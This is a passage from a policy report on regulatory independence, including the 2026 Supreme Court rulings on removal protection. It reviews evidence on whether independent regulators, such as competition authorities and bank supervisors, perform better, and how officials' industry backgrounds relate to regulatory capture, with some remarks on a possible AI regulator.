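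The earlier study did find that legal independence protected agency heads from removal. One year after appointment, in an agency with average legal independence, a head with ties to an opposition party was 3.8 times as likely to lose the job as a head without party ties. The ratio fell to 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three. In agencies with greater legal independence, this added risk shrank or disappeared. The numbers were small, however. After two years, only 25 heads with opposition ties were still in agencies whose legal independence was low enough for the added risk to apply.

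Together, the two studies suggest that legal protection does more to prevent dismissals than to keep parties out of appointments. Preventing dismissals can still limit a government's power over time. If a government appoints an ally for six years and loses office after two, its successor has to work with that person for the remaining four. The regulator is then independent of the new government because its head is loyal to the previous one.

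### When the legal protection disappears

A regulator can also lose its legal protection, though this has been fairly rare in Western Europe. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) found that elected officials had not taken back delegated powers widely or for long. European law is one reason. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) reports that EU legislation, court rulings and the threat of legal action by the European Commission have stopped national governments from weakening their regulators. The United Kingdom also rarely took powers back, but it had strengthened its regulators before EU law required it.

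In the United States, the Supreme Court removed one of the main legal protections for regulators' independence in a single day. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five members who serve staggered seven-year terms. Its statute allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds. Both sued, although Bedoya later resigned.

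The dismissals contradicted *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision about another FTC commissioner, whom President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed. The Court upheld the protection because it viewed the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress went on to create many agencies, expecting them to have some independence from the White House.

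On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with Article II of the Constitution, which vests the executive power in the president. The FTC writes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses, decides cases in-house and files civil suits, and the majority treated all of this as executive power. Roberts wrote that the commission "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). On this reasoning, a president who needs a reason to dismiss commissioners does not control them. Roberts added that the 1935 approach had "not withstood the test of time" (reported in Common Dreams, 2026).

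Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. Kagan had already objected in September 2025, when the Court let Slaughter's dismissal take effect while it considered the case. She warned that a president with this power could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. She objected that Congress had chosen to insulate these agencies and the president could now undo that choice by dismissing people.

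The disagreement is about who should control a regulator, the president or a board that Congress has shielded from the president. Industry could have a lot of influence or a little under either arrangement.

### The Federal Reserve and what Congress can still protect

The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook over allegations, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while the litigation continued. The majority held that the governors' protection is constitutional and entitles them to notice and a chance to respond before removal, neither of which Cook had adequately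 received (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026).

According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the exception rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. But the Federal Reserve also supervises banks, and that work looks much more like the FTC's than setting interest rates does. Jones Day notes that concurring and dissenting justices asked how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors keep their protection.

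Congress can no longer protect the heads of most other agencies from removal without cause. That presumably includes the heads of a federal AI regulator with powers like the FTC's. The ruling concerned removal, so Congress can still require fixed terms, Senate confirmation and limits on how many members may come from one party, but these now offer less protection. The president can cut a seven-year term short. If the law allows no more than three of five members to belong to one party, the president can still dismiss the other two and leave their seats empty.

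Dismissal rules carry so little weight in Gilardi's index that a regulator's score would fall by only about 0.04 if its head and board both lost for-cause protection. A researcher who read only the FTC's statute would record no change, because the clause on inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance remains until Congress repeals it.

The decision did not directly address civil servants or "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of a more senior appointee, but Jones Day expects arguments that the president may remove them at will too. These groups include many of the people who inspect firms, test products and draft rules, so losing their protection could affect a regulator's daily work more than the loss of protection for its board. It is unclear which bodies, if any, could join the Federal Reserve as exceptions. Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily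 come with executive power", but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve. An agency that only tests products or gives advice might argue that it belongs with them, while one that writes binding rules and sues companies would have a much weaker case.

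## Do more independent regulators perform better?

Regulators with more legal independence tend to score somewhat better on several measures of performance, but nobody has firmly established that independence is the reason. The most favourable results are for bank supervisors and competition authorities, which enforce the law against cartels and monopolies. Studies of foreign investment, consumer prices and electricity have found mixed effects or none. Almost all of this research measures independence from politicians, and hardly any of it can show whether a regulator favours industry.

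Independence could help for two main reasons. Politicians close to an election may want low electricity prices or easy credit and leave a later government to deal with the consequences, whereas an official with a fixed term can wait for a policy to produce results. An independent agency may also know more, because it can hire specialists and outside consultants without asking a ministry. But fewer people check its work, so it can skip steps or investigate complaints superficially. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty have argued that officials with secure jobs become experts only if they care about the policy, and that the rest will make little effort.

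### Star ratings for competition authorities

In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014, with 315 yearly observations. They left out authorities that were part of a ministry and scored the legal independence of the rest from 18 provisions, using the same kind of statistical model as in their earlier index.

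The performance ratings come from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that gives competition authorities one to five stars each year. The publication surveys people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and about one in seven reply. Its staff combine the replies with their own interviews and figures on budgets, staffing and caseloads. Authorities earn stars for winning in court, using sophisticated economic analysis and taking on politically awkward cases, such as abuses by former state monopolies. The publication rates how well an authority works and deliberately does not assess whether markets became more competitive.

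Behind each rating, Koop and Hanretty assume an underlying quality of work that nobody observes directly:

q = βx + c + ε.

Here x stands for the authority's features, such as its independence and staff size, and β for the effect of each feature. c is a country-specific level of quality, and ε is random variation. A series of thresholds converts q into the observed rating, as in the model of legal independence.

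An authority that is average in every respect has a 20% chance of receiving at least four stars. If it moves to the top fifth for independence and nothing else changes, its chance rises to just over 40%. If it moves instead to the top fifth for formal accountability to politicians, its chance falls to 11.6%.

The gain from independence looks larger than the loss from accountability partly because the average authority starts with only a 20% chance of reaching four stars, which puts it 0.84 below the four-star threshold on the quality scale. If quality rises by 0.6, the chance increases to about 41%, a gain of 21 points. If quality falls by 0.6, the chance drops to about 7%, a loss of only 13 points, because a 20% chance has little room to fall.

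The accountability provisions were mostly duties to send politicians annual plans, budgets and reports. This paperwork may take staff time away from cases, or the authority may start to anticipate what politicians want to read. The negative effect was not significant in every version of the analysis, so the safer conclusion is that these duties did not help. Koop and Hanretty would keep some form of accountability even if it lowers quality, because unelected officials make decisions that affect the whole economy.

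Larger authorities and those with wider powers, such as the power to write binding rules, also received better ratings. Adding 100 staff to an average authority helped less than moving it to the top fifth for independence. But the model's coefficient implies that doubling competition staff would raise the chance of four stars from 20% to about 40%, roughly as much as the gain in independence would. The staffing result disappeared when Koop and Hanretty divided staff numbers by the size of the economy, so it may partly reflect the standing of authorities in large countries.

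### What the average hides

Individual authorities vary far more than the average effect suggests. The table shows some of the scores Koop and Hanretty report. Higher scores mean more legal independence, and scores can be negative because the scale has no natural zero.

| Competition authority | Legal independence | Stars at the start and end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico (2013–2014) | 2.17 | 3 and 3 |
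| US Federal Trade Commission (2004–2014) | 1.52 | 4.5 and 5 |
| Turkey (2011–2014) | 1.48 | 2.5 and 3 |
| Japan (2004–2014) | 1.31 | 3 and 4.5 |
| France (2009–2014) | −0.09 | 4 and 5 |
| Denmark (2004–2014) | −1.43 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Germany's Bundeskartellamt (2004–2014) | −1.44 | 4 and 5 |
| Poland (2007–2014) | −3.52 | 2.5 and 3 |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members then still had for-cause removal protection, fits the theory well, but Germany's Bundeskartellamt does not. The Bundeskartellamt had almost exactly the same legal independence as the Danish authority, yet it finished the period with five stars and the Danish authority with two and a half. Turkey's authority had nearly as much legal independence as the FTC but about two fewer stars.

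The laws may matter less than how governments behave under them. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in a Bank of England working paper, describe a similar contrast between bank supervisors in Germany and Turkey. Germany's finance ministry supervises the regulator, BaFin, and approves its budget, but the International Monetary Fund found no evidence in 2016 that the ministry had influenced BaFin's supervisory decisions. Turkey's bank regulator had strong legal independence, but the Fund saw several ways the government might influence it.

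Copying the Bundeskartellamt's statute would therefore be risky for a government without Germany's habits of restraint. The average effect is more useful to a country that cannot count on such restraint, although strong legal protection may also work less well there.

### Foreign investment and consumer prices

Good work by a competition authority should eventually benefit the economy. *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Guidi, 2015) looked for such benefits in the 27 countries that belonged to the European Union in 2009. Guidi reasoned that foreign companies would invest more if they trusted the authority not to favour domestic rivals, and that firms would be less likely to fix prices if they expected strict enforcement. He combined 34 indicators of legal independence into an index from 0 to 1 and tracked it from 1993 to 2009, with 432 observations.

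Guidi found no support for either prediction. With controls for 18 economic and political factors, independence was not significantly linked to foreign direct investment or consumer prices. In both cases the standard error was larger than the estimated effect.

His results are weak evidence against independence, because both outcomes are only distantly related to an authority's daily work. In the full analysis of foreign investment, none of the control variables was significant either. If the analysis could not detect an effect of economic growth or interest rates, it was unlikely to detect an effect of a competition authority's statute. For prices, Guidi predicted a lower price level but used annual inflation. An authority that broke up cartels might lower prices once, and inflation would then return to its previous rate even though customers went on paying less. Guidi himself notes that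 the sectors where firms can profit from breaking competition law are probably too small to affect overall prices in the economy.

The effect of legal independence also weakens at each step between the law and the market. Suppose legal independence correlates at 0.5 with independence in practice, which correlates at 0.5 with the quality of the authority's work, which in turn correlates at 0.5 with lower prices. If the law affects prices in no other way, its correlation with lower prices is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. With 27 countries whose laws change slowly, such a small correlation would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

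The two studies of competition authorities also compare different things. Guidi gives a country without an independent authority a score of zero, so he is partly comparing countries that have such an authority with countries that don't. Koop and Hanretty compare only independent authorities with one another, because they do not regard a ministry department as just the least independent kind of agency. Independence could therefore improve an authority's work, as Koop and Hanretty found, without having an effect large enough for Guidi to detect.

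### Telephone companies that belong to the state

Telecoms regulation offers a more direct test of favouritism. When European countries opened their telephone markets, new companies had to pay the former monopoly to connect calls to the monopoly's customers. A high connection fee protected the former monopoly from competition and also earned money for the government where the state still owned shares in it. *The effects of public ownership and regulatory independence on regulatory outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) examined these fees from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries then in the European Union.

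In simplified form, they tested whether

fee = a + bS − dSI,

where S is the share of the former monopoly that the state owns and I is the regulator's independence. With invented numbers, let a be 1 cent a minute, b be 0.5 and d be 0.4. If the state owns half the company and the regulator has no independence, the fee is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 cents. If the regulator has full independence, the fee is 1 + 0.25 − 0.20 = 1.05 cents, close to what a fully private company would charge.

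Edwards and Waverman found that fees were higher where the state owned more of the former monopoly, and that legal protections for the regulator reduced the difference. Because the government had a financial stake in the company's success, distance from politicians also gave the regulator distance from the company. The government has no such stake in a private company, so the finding is good evidence that independence can limit one kind of favouritism, but much weaker evidence about the kind that private companies might obtain.

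### Power stations in developing countries

The credibility argument that Gilardi tested applies strongly to electricity in developing countries, where a government facing protests over bills may hold prices below cost. Cubbin and Stern (2006), in *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity*, studied 28 developing economies from 1980 to 2001. They measured whether a country had a regulatory law and how well its regulatory arrangements met accepted governance standards, a broader measure than legal independence alone.

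Countries with such a law and better governance had more generating capacity per person, and the advantage kept growing for more than ten years. The delay makes sense if investors wait to see how a new regulator behaves, and it means a study covering only the first few years after a reform could miss much of the benefit. Cubbin and Stern controlled for privatisation and competition, and compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain the result.

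*Electricity sector reform in developing countries* (2007) was less encouraging. It covered 36 developing and transitional countries from 1985 to 2003 and examined capacity, output, labour productivity and how fully power stations ran. Privatisation and regulation brought no obvious gains on their own, although some combinations of reforms helped. Introducing competition improved performance. The two studies used different countries, outcomes and measures of regulation, so their findings may not contradict each other. The difference does suggest that a regulator achieves more when other reforms support it.

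Practice may also matter more than law where governments often ignore the rules. Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger's (2000) survey of central bank research found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in OECD countries. In developing countries, indices of legal independence explained little about inflation, and how often a country replaced its central bank governor was a better guide.

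### Bank supervisors and bad loans

Bank supervision may be the best place to look for an effect, because supervisors directly try to influence the outcome researchers measure. Banks make fewer bad loans (loans not repaid on time) when a supervisor makes them hold more capital and check borrowers more carefully. Politicians may resist these requirements because restricting credit is unpopular. They may also want banks to lend to politically connected firms, whose loans tend to be riskier.

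Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth's 2020 working paper covered more than 3,000 banks in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019, although only 39 countries remained in the main analysis after all the controls were added. They used a hierarchical model, which accounts for similarities among banks in the same country. In the year after a reform that increased the supervisor's legal independence, bad loans as a share of all loans were 2.8 percentage points lower. Banks' costs also fell relative to their income, and their interest margins did not change significantly.

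Some of the paper's other estimates are too large to be believable effects of a change in the law. The paper measures growth in lending as a difference in logarithms, so its coefficient of −0.177 would mean that banks' loans were about 16% smaller after a reform than they would otherwise have been, although the paper reports a fall of 0.18%. Its coefficient for the volatility of profits, about −1.6 in logarithms, would mean a fall of roughly four-fifths. Reforms probably coincided with other events, such as a credit slump or a clean-up of the banks, and the figure of 2.8 points may include their effects too.

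Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2025) extended the index to 98 countries in the published version of *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* They scored the level of independence instead of only recording when a reform took place. The index's five components are who appoints the supervisor's head, who can remove them, how long they serve, whether the government must approve the supervisor's rules, and whether it must approve the supervisor's budget. According to their conference slides, the analysis covered about 2,500 banks in 69 countries.

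The estimated benefit was much smaller. *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) reports that a one-unit rise in the index was associated with a 0.4 percentage point fall in the share of loans that were bad. For a bank with £10 billion in loans, 5% of them bad, that would mean £460 million in bad loans instead of £500 million. This is a modest improvement for one bank but would be valuable across a whole banking system. The link held for large and small banks and for rich and emerging economies, and was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor. The legal independence of the central bank itself, which mainly concerns monetary policy, was not linked to bad loans.

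Two results make the finding less certain. The effect was no longer significant when Fraccaroli and colleagues replaced their index with other researchers' measures of supervisory independence. They have good reasons to prefer their own index, since one of the alternatives mixes independence with accountability and legal liability, and another does not change over time, but a strong effect should ideally survive a change of measure. The results for banking crises were also less robust, and crises are too rare for the data to show whether independence prevents them.

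However, an earlier study of the 2007–2008 crisis, by Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011) in *The Economic Crisis*, found that countries with better supervisory governance had been less resilient. The 2013 version drew on 102 countries. Good governance probably did not make banks weaker. Countries with large financial sectors may have had both well-designed supervisors and the banks most exposed to the crisis, which would make good supervision look harmful. The same problem can also make independence look better than it is.

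### Cause and effect

A government that gives its competition authority more legal independence may also be fighting corruption, hiring better civil servants and reforming its courts, any of which could improve the authority's work. Koop and Hanretty controlled for how effective each country's government was, and the effect of independence remained. But their model also includes a separate level of quality for each country, which they assumed was unrelated to legal independence. If countries with a strong tradition of competition policy give their authorities more legal independence and also run them better, the estimated effect of independence includes part of the effect of that tradition.

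Comparing each country with itself over time would avoid that problem, but only five countries changed their laws enough to move Koop and Hanretty's scores by more than half a unit. Four of their authorities gained independence. Greece's rating rose from 2.5 stars to 3 and later to 3.5, Mexico's rose from 2.5 to 3, and Spain's and Portugal's stayed at 4 and 3. Poland's authority lost a great deal of independence, and its rating fell from 3 stars to 2.5 before recovering to 3. These changes lean in the expected direction, but they are small, and the Greek reform came during a debt crisis that brought many other reforms. Japan's authority gained 1.5 stars without any change in its legal independence.

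In telecoms and energy, countries often set up an independent regulator when they opened the market to competition, so a fall in prices could come from the regulator, the new competitors or both. Koop and Hanretty chose to study competition policy partly to avoid this problem, since competition law applies to markets that already exist.

Banking reforms often follow a crisis, when bad loans are high and likely to fall whatever the government does. Suppose a country strengthens its supervisor when 10% of loans are bad, and the share falls to 7% within three years. If a similar country without a reform went from 10% to 7.5% over the same period, the best estimate of the reform's effect is 0.5 points rather than the full 3. That estimate assumes that the two countries would have recovered at the same pace without the reform. Many of the reforms in the 2020 working paper took place in 2003 and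 2011, and those of 2011 and 2012 were probably a reaction to the financial crisis, according to the paper.

Researchers can reduce these problems in several ways. They can use data on individual banks, because trouble at one bank is unlikely to make a country rewrite its laws, although trouble at many banks could. They can also use an instrument, something that affects a supervisor's independence but can affect bad loans only through that independence. Fraccaroli and colleagues report that their result holds with an instrument. This makes it more credible that independence reduces bad loans, provided the instrument has no other influence on them, an assumption that statistics alone cannot prove.

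Many of the people who rate competition authorities are lawyers who represent companies before those authorities, and the direction of any resulting bias is unclear. They may rate an authority highly for being predictable and easy to deal with, or for being vigorous, since investigations bring them work. Koop and Hanretty argue that lawyers and economists are better judges than business executives, who may prefer lenient enforcement. The star ratings correlate at only about 0.4 with executives' views of how well competition policy works.

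The rating also partly measures independence itself, because an authority earns stars for pursuing politically sensitive cases, which is close to what independence means in practice. Legal independence would therefore correlate somewhat with stars even if it did nothing for the rest of the authority's work. This makes the result less informative about expertise or sound analysis.

### How a captured regulator would score

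A captured regulator could do well on many of these measures. *Global Competition Review* gives credit to authorities that judge business practices by their economic effects instead of treating some practices as illegal in themselves. Good economic arguments support that approach, but it can make a case slower and harder for the authority to win. If an authority's officials had come to see markets as companies' lawyers and economists do, it might lose cases that a less sympathetic authority would have won and still earn a high rating for its analysis. The lawyers and economists who supply the ratings would be poorly placed to notice this cultural capture.

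Investment is an ambiguous measure too. Investors build power stations when they trust a regulator to treat them fairly, but also when it lets them charge too much. More generating capacity per person could therefore reflect credible regulation, capture or both. Foreign investors might also prefer a country whose competition authority rarely acts against them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether customers paid more than the cost of supply, including a fair return to investors.

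The fall in bad loans seems harder to attribute to favouritism, since a supervisor that favoured banks would presumably let them take more risks. But banks have some discretion over when to classify a loan as bad, and a lenient supervisor may let them delay. A newly independent supervisor that forced banks to admit their losses could cause reported bad loans to rise at first. The fall is encouraging, but it would be more convincing alongside evidence that supervisors had inspected banks more strictly or punished violations more often.

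Telephone connection fees are the best of these measures for detecting capture, because a high fee directly benefits the former monopoly at its rivals' expense. But researchers need to compare the fee with the cost of connecting a call, since a regulator may allow a high fee simply because the network is expensive to run.

Studies of competition authorities may also understate the risk of capture at many other regulators. A competition authority covers the whole economy, so a company that wants leniency in one case may want strict enforcement against a supplier in the next. Koop and Hanretty warn that capture is much more likely when a regulator oversees a single sector, and suggest that studies of such regulators may also need to measure independence from the industry. A regulator that oversaw only a handful of frontier AI developers would be an extreme case.

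Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth expect an independent supervisor to be less exposed to banks that lobby the government, but they note that banks can still lobby the supervisor's officials, bribe them or offer them jobs. Their independence index, like Gilardi's, does not record whether officials come from the industry or later join it.

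## Does it matter who sits on the board and where officials come from?

Officials who used to work in an industry tend to hold views and make decisions somewhat closer to what the industry wants, though this is probably partly because governments that want lighter regulation appoint them. The evidence is strongest for central bankers and bank supervisors. It is weaker for ordinary staff, whose backgrounds seem to affect their attitudes more than their enforcement. The case for particular board structures, such as a certain size or voting rule, rests mainly on argument rather than evidence.

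### One head or several

A regulator with a single head can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad decision. But a firm that wants a favour has to persuade only one person, rather than a majority of a board.

Suppose that any one person has a 20% chance of wrongly siding with a developer in a case before an AI regulator. A single head would then do so 20% of the time. A majority of three members, each judging separately, would do so with a probability of

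3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10%, and a majority of five would do so about 6% of the time. The gain vanishes if the members all start from the same assumptions, because then they are wrong together. If most of them lean towards the developer, a board makes matters worse: with a 60% chance for each person, a majority of five would side with the developer 68% of the time.

Requiring a large majority on the board protects the public only when a firm needs the board to act. If approving a new product takes four votes out of five, the firm has to persuade four members, but if a fine takes four votes, the firm can block it by persuading two.

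Staggered terms slow down changes to a board's membership. If one seat on a five-member board falls vacant each year, a new government needs three years to appoint a majority. That delays a minister who wants to fill the board with the industry's allies, but also one who wants to clean up a captured board. Where the law limits how many members may come from one party, the minority members have a reason to expose favours to the industry, though perhaps not if both parties are close to it. A consumer representative can ask awkward questions but can rarely win a vote alone, and may have to rely on the industry's figures.

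These arguments are plausible, but research has concentrated on the people who fill the seats, including seats that the law reserves for the industry.

### Boards that the industry controls

US states let boards made up largely of practitioners license many occupations, from dentistry to hairdressing. The members know the work well, but they also decide who may compete with them.

North Carolina's dental board had eight members: six practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer representative. When non-dentists began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices rather than harm to customers. State law did not specify that teeth whitening counted as dentistry, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling these competitors to stop, and they did.

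The Federal Trade Commission decided that the board had broken competition law, and cited a good deal of evidence that the cheaper service was safe. The board argued that it was exempt as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board, holding that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is exempt from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that an industry can capture officials in many other ways, and that courts are badly placed to tell when this has happened.

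This is very clear evidence of capture, because most of the board's members earned money from whitening teeth and the letters removed their cheaper rivals. The consumer representative could not have outvoted six dentists. But the case is a poor guide to regulators whose members gave up their industry jobs when they joined, because those members no longer profit directly from their decisions.

The regional Federal Reserve Banks in the United States are a milder example. Member banks nominate a third of the directors, who keep their main jobs at the banks. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2023) summarises three studies of these boards. Adams (2017) and Black and Dlugosz (2018) found that a bank received more lenient supervision and better information when someone connected to it became a director. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage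 (2019) found that connected banks held less capital, which leaves them less able to absorb losses. Even a minority of industry seats may therefore give some firms an advantage.

### Central bankers who came from finance

Most regulators require their leaders to leave the industry before taking office. Their old jobs can then influence their decisions only through beliefs, friendships or the hope of going back. Central banks are useful for testing whether this happens, because almost every country has one and their leaders' careers are public.

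Christopher Adolph studied central banks in twenty rich democracies over half a century in *Paper Autonomy, Private Ambition* (2003), then dozens of central banks in rich and developing countries in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013). Central banks with many former financiers on their boards delivered lower inflation, while those with many former civil servants delivered higher inflation. In countries with weak labour movements, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, the former financiers also delivered higher unemployment, according to Adolph's *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*. He attributes these differences partly to the values people learn at work and partly to the jobs they hope to get later.

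Many governments tell their central banks to pursue lower inflation, which is why it is not a sign of capture. But Adolph argues that independence affects policy only because it lets officials follow their own preferences, so their backgrounds should matter more when the law protects them better. On this view, making a regulator independent of politicians also makes the choice of its members more important.

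Two studies of financial deregulation bear more directly on capture. *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* (Mishra and Reshef, 2019) covers the careers of all central bank governors from 1970 to 2011. About a fifth had worked in the financial sector. Countries deregulated finance 50% faster under these governors than under others, even with controls for the government's political orientation, recent crises and other factors. The difference was larger where finance was still tightly regulated and there were more rules to remove.

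Mishra and Reshef also report roughly three times more deregulation over an average term of 5.6 years. This figure probably compares the extra deregulation over a whole term with the total for a single ordinary year, since 5.6 × 0.5 = 2.8. Compared with an ordinary term of the same length, the increase is still 50%, because the rate is 50% higher every year.

Wirsching (2018), in *The revolving door for political elites*, studied 165 governors and 392 finance ministers in 32 OECD countries between 1973 and 2005, leaving out undemocratic periods. About 30% of the governors and 16% of the ministers had worked in finance. An index from 0 to 1 measured how far each country had deregulated its financial sector. In simplified form, Wirsching estimated

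yearly change in the index = a + bF − cD,

where F is 1 if the governor had worked in finance and 0 otherwise, and D is the previous year's index. D is there because a country that has already deregulated has less left to do. The full analysis also accounted for banking crises, the government's politics, reforms in neighbouring countries and permanent differences between countries.

The deregulation index rose by about 0.016 a year under governors with no background in finance. It rose by about 0.013 a year more under those with one, which is about 83% faster. Over an average term of 6.2 years, the total rise would be about 0.18 instead of 0.10. Wirsching describes this as an increase of "about five times", but that again compares the extra rise over a whole term with the rise in a single year under a governor with no finance background.

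The estimate is not very robust. It was significant only at the 10% level in most versions of the analysis. It lost significance when Wirsching included the backgrounds of governors and ministers together, and in some versions that treated years with two governors differently. The estimated effect for finance ministers was close to zero. Wirsching suggests that a minister's years in politics may weaken the influence of an earlier career. Norman Lamont, for example, spent more than ten years in public posts between working for the bank NM Rothschild and becoming the UK's finance minister in 1990.

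Deregulation is also a doubtful measure of capture. Wirsching's index covers interest rate ceilings, state ownership of banks and barriers to new competitors, and existing banks may well want to keep the barriers. It also covers the quality of bank supervision, so a higher score does not always mean weaker oversight.

Other results suggest that beliefs matter more than loyalty to an old employer. Mishra and Reshef found a similar link for governors who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, which does not profit from deregulation as a private bank might. In Wirsching's data, the estimated effect of a degree from a top US graduate school was more than twice that of a job in finance. If former bankers deregulate because they believe in free markets, rules against favouring former employers will not change their decisions.

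### Did governments choose them in order to deregulate?

A government that wants to deregulate may appoint a former banker as governor because that person agrees with it. The governor would then carry out a policy the government had already chosen. Wirsching cites Mexico as an example of a banker's influence. In 1982, Miguel Mancera replaced Carlos Tello as governor. Mancera had worked for the country's largest bank and opposed controls on finance, while Tello had helped design the nationalisation of the banks. Mexico later sold the banks back to private owners. But it also had a new president that year, who had his own reasons to change course.

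An example with invented numbers shows how such choices can mislead. Suppose half of all governments want to deregulate and raise the index by 0.03 a year, while the rest raise it by 0.01, whoever runs the central bank. If the deregulating governments choose a former banker 40% of the time and the other governments 20% of the time, the index rises by an average of 0.023 a year under former bankers and 0.019 under others. Former bankers appear to speed up deregulation by about a quarter, although they have no effect. If the shares are 60% and 10%, the apparent effect grows to 68%.

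Governments would therefore have to choose officials very selectively for their choices to explain the whole difference that Wirsching found, but those choices could easily explain part of it. Both studies control for the government's politics, but two right-wing governments may still differ greatly in how much they want to deregulate. Mishra and Reshef write that they "cannot assert causality", and Wirsching makes no causal claim either. The problem may also be growing. *(In)dependent Central Banks*, by Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, found that appointments of governors had become more politically motivated since the 1980s, especially after major reforms to make central banks independent.

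People also choose their own careers. Someone who already believes in free markets may be more likely to take a job at a bank and, later, to deregulate. Wirsching considers this explanation less likely, because few people think about financial regulation before adulthood, but does not rule it out.

A limit on industry appointments should change a regulator's decisions if work in an industry changes people's views. If governments instead choose people who already agree with them, they can respond to the limit by appointing a sympathetic academic.

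### Former bankers as bank supervisors

Colonnello and colleagues collected data on the careers of 185 executive directors at 13 national agencies that directly supervise banks in the ten largest economies of the European Union from 2002 to 2019. Around a third had worked in finance. Many countries restrict the jobs directors can take after they leave, but few restrict recruitment from the industry.

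The study used share prices to measure what investors expected from new directors. If investors expect a director to make supervision costlier for banks, bank shares should fall on news of the appointment. Shares fell by 0.2% on average when the new director had no background in finance, a loss of €20 million for a bank worth €10 billion. They did not change significantly when the director had such a background. When a bank's former employee joined the supervisor, that bank's shares rose.

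Investors might simply have thought that former bankers were more competent. Colonnello and colleagues tested this by comparing appointments in good and bad times. If competence explained the reaction, share prices should respond better in a recession, when banks are less attractive employers and supervisors should find it easier to recruit talented people, but they responded worse. Reactions to national appointments also weakened after the European Central Bank took over supervising important banks, which suggests that investors had been reacting to the directors' power over supervision.

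Share prices reflect only what investors expect, and investors could be wrong. But supervisors with more former financiers on their boards also oversaw banks that held less capital and grew faster, mainly before the European Central Bank took over supervision. These estimates are imprecise, and selection could again explain them, because a government that wants its banks to grow may appoint supervisors who will allow it. Colonnello and colleagues call for research on actual supervisory decisions. For now, it is plausible that former bankers supervise more leniently, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

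### Staff who came from the industry

Board members decide policy, but their staff inspect the firms and decide what to report. According to *I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014), about half of the supervisors at the two Dutch financial authorities came from the industry. The paper's anonymous survey of staff there is a rare attempt to measure the outlook that Kwak described as a source of cultural capture.

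They asked supervisors how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and whether they called the sector "we" or "they". Supervisors who had worked in finance for longer tended to identify with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so years in the industry accounted for about 3% of the variation in identification. Identification did not weaken with time at the authority.

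Supervisors who identified more strongly with the sector also rated their own job performance lower. The survey asked them to judge their performance as their boss would, on points such as whether they completed their assigned duties. Veltrop and de Haan estimated that longer experience in finance lowered performance very slightly by strengthening identification with the sector, with an estimated effect between −0.07 and −0.02.

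The survey is better evidence about identity than about capture. None of the performance questions that Veltrop and de Haan quote is about leniency towards banks, and a supervisor can complete every assigned duty while trusting banks far too much. Supervisors' ratings of their own work correlated only weakly, at 0.17, with their formal yearly evaluations. Those who still felt they belonged in finance may simply have been less happy at the authority and judged their own work more harshly.

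Supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession showed no significant fall in performance, even if they also identified with finance. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend courses and professional associations to strengthen this identity. The idea is sensible and inexpensive, and it would let a regulator keep hiring from the industry, but nobody in the study was randomly assigned to such a course.

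*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), an Australian study of enforcement, examined nursing home inspectors and found three separate attitudes that people might call capture: identification with the industry, sympathy for the problems that homes faced in meeting standards, and reluctance to be tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be more reluctant to be tough. Their past jobs did not predict the other two attitudes, which were more common among inspectors who hoped for a future job in the industry.

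Neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much of how tough their enforcement was. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a trait that people carry from job to job. They called restrictions on hiring from the industry a flawed policy. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave, so an agency could become softer over time without hiring anyone from the industry.

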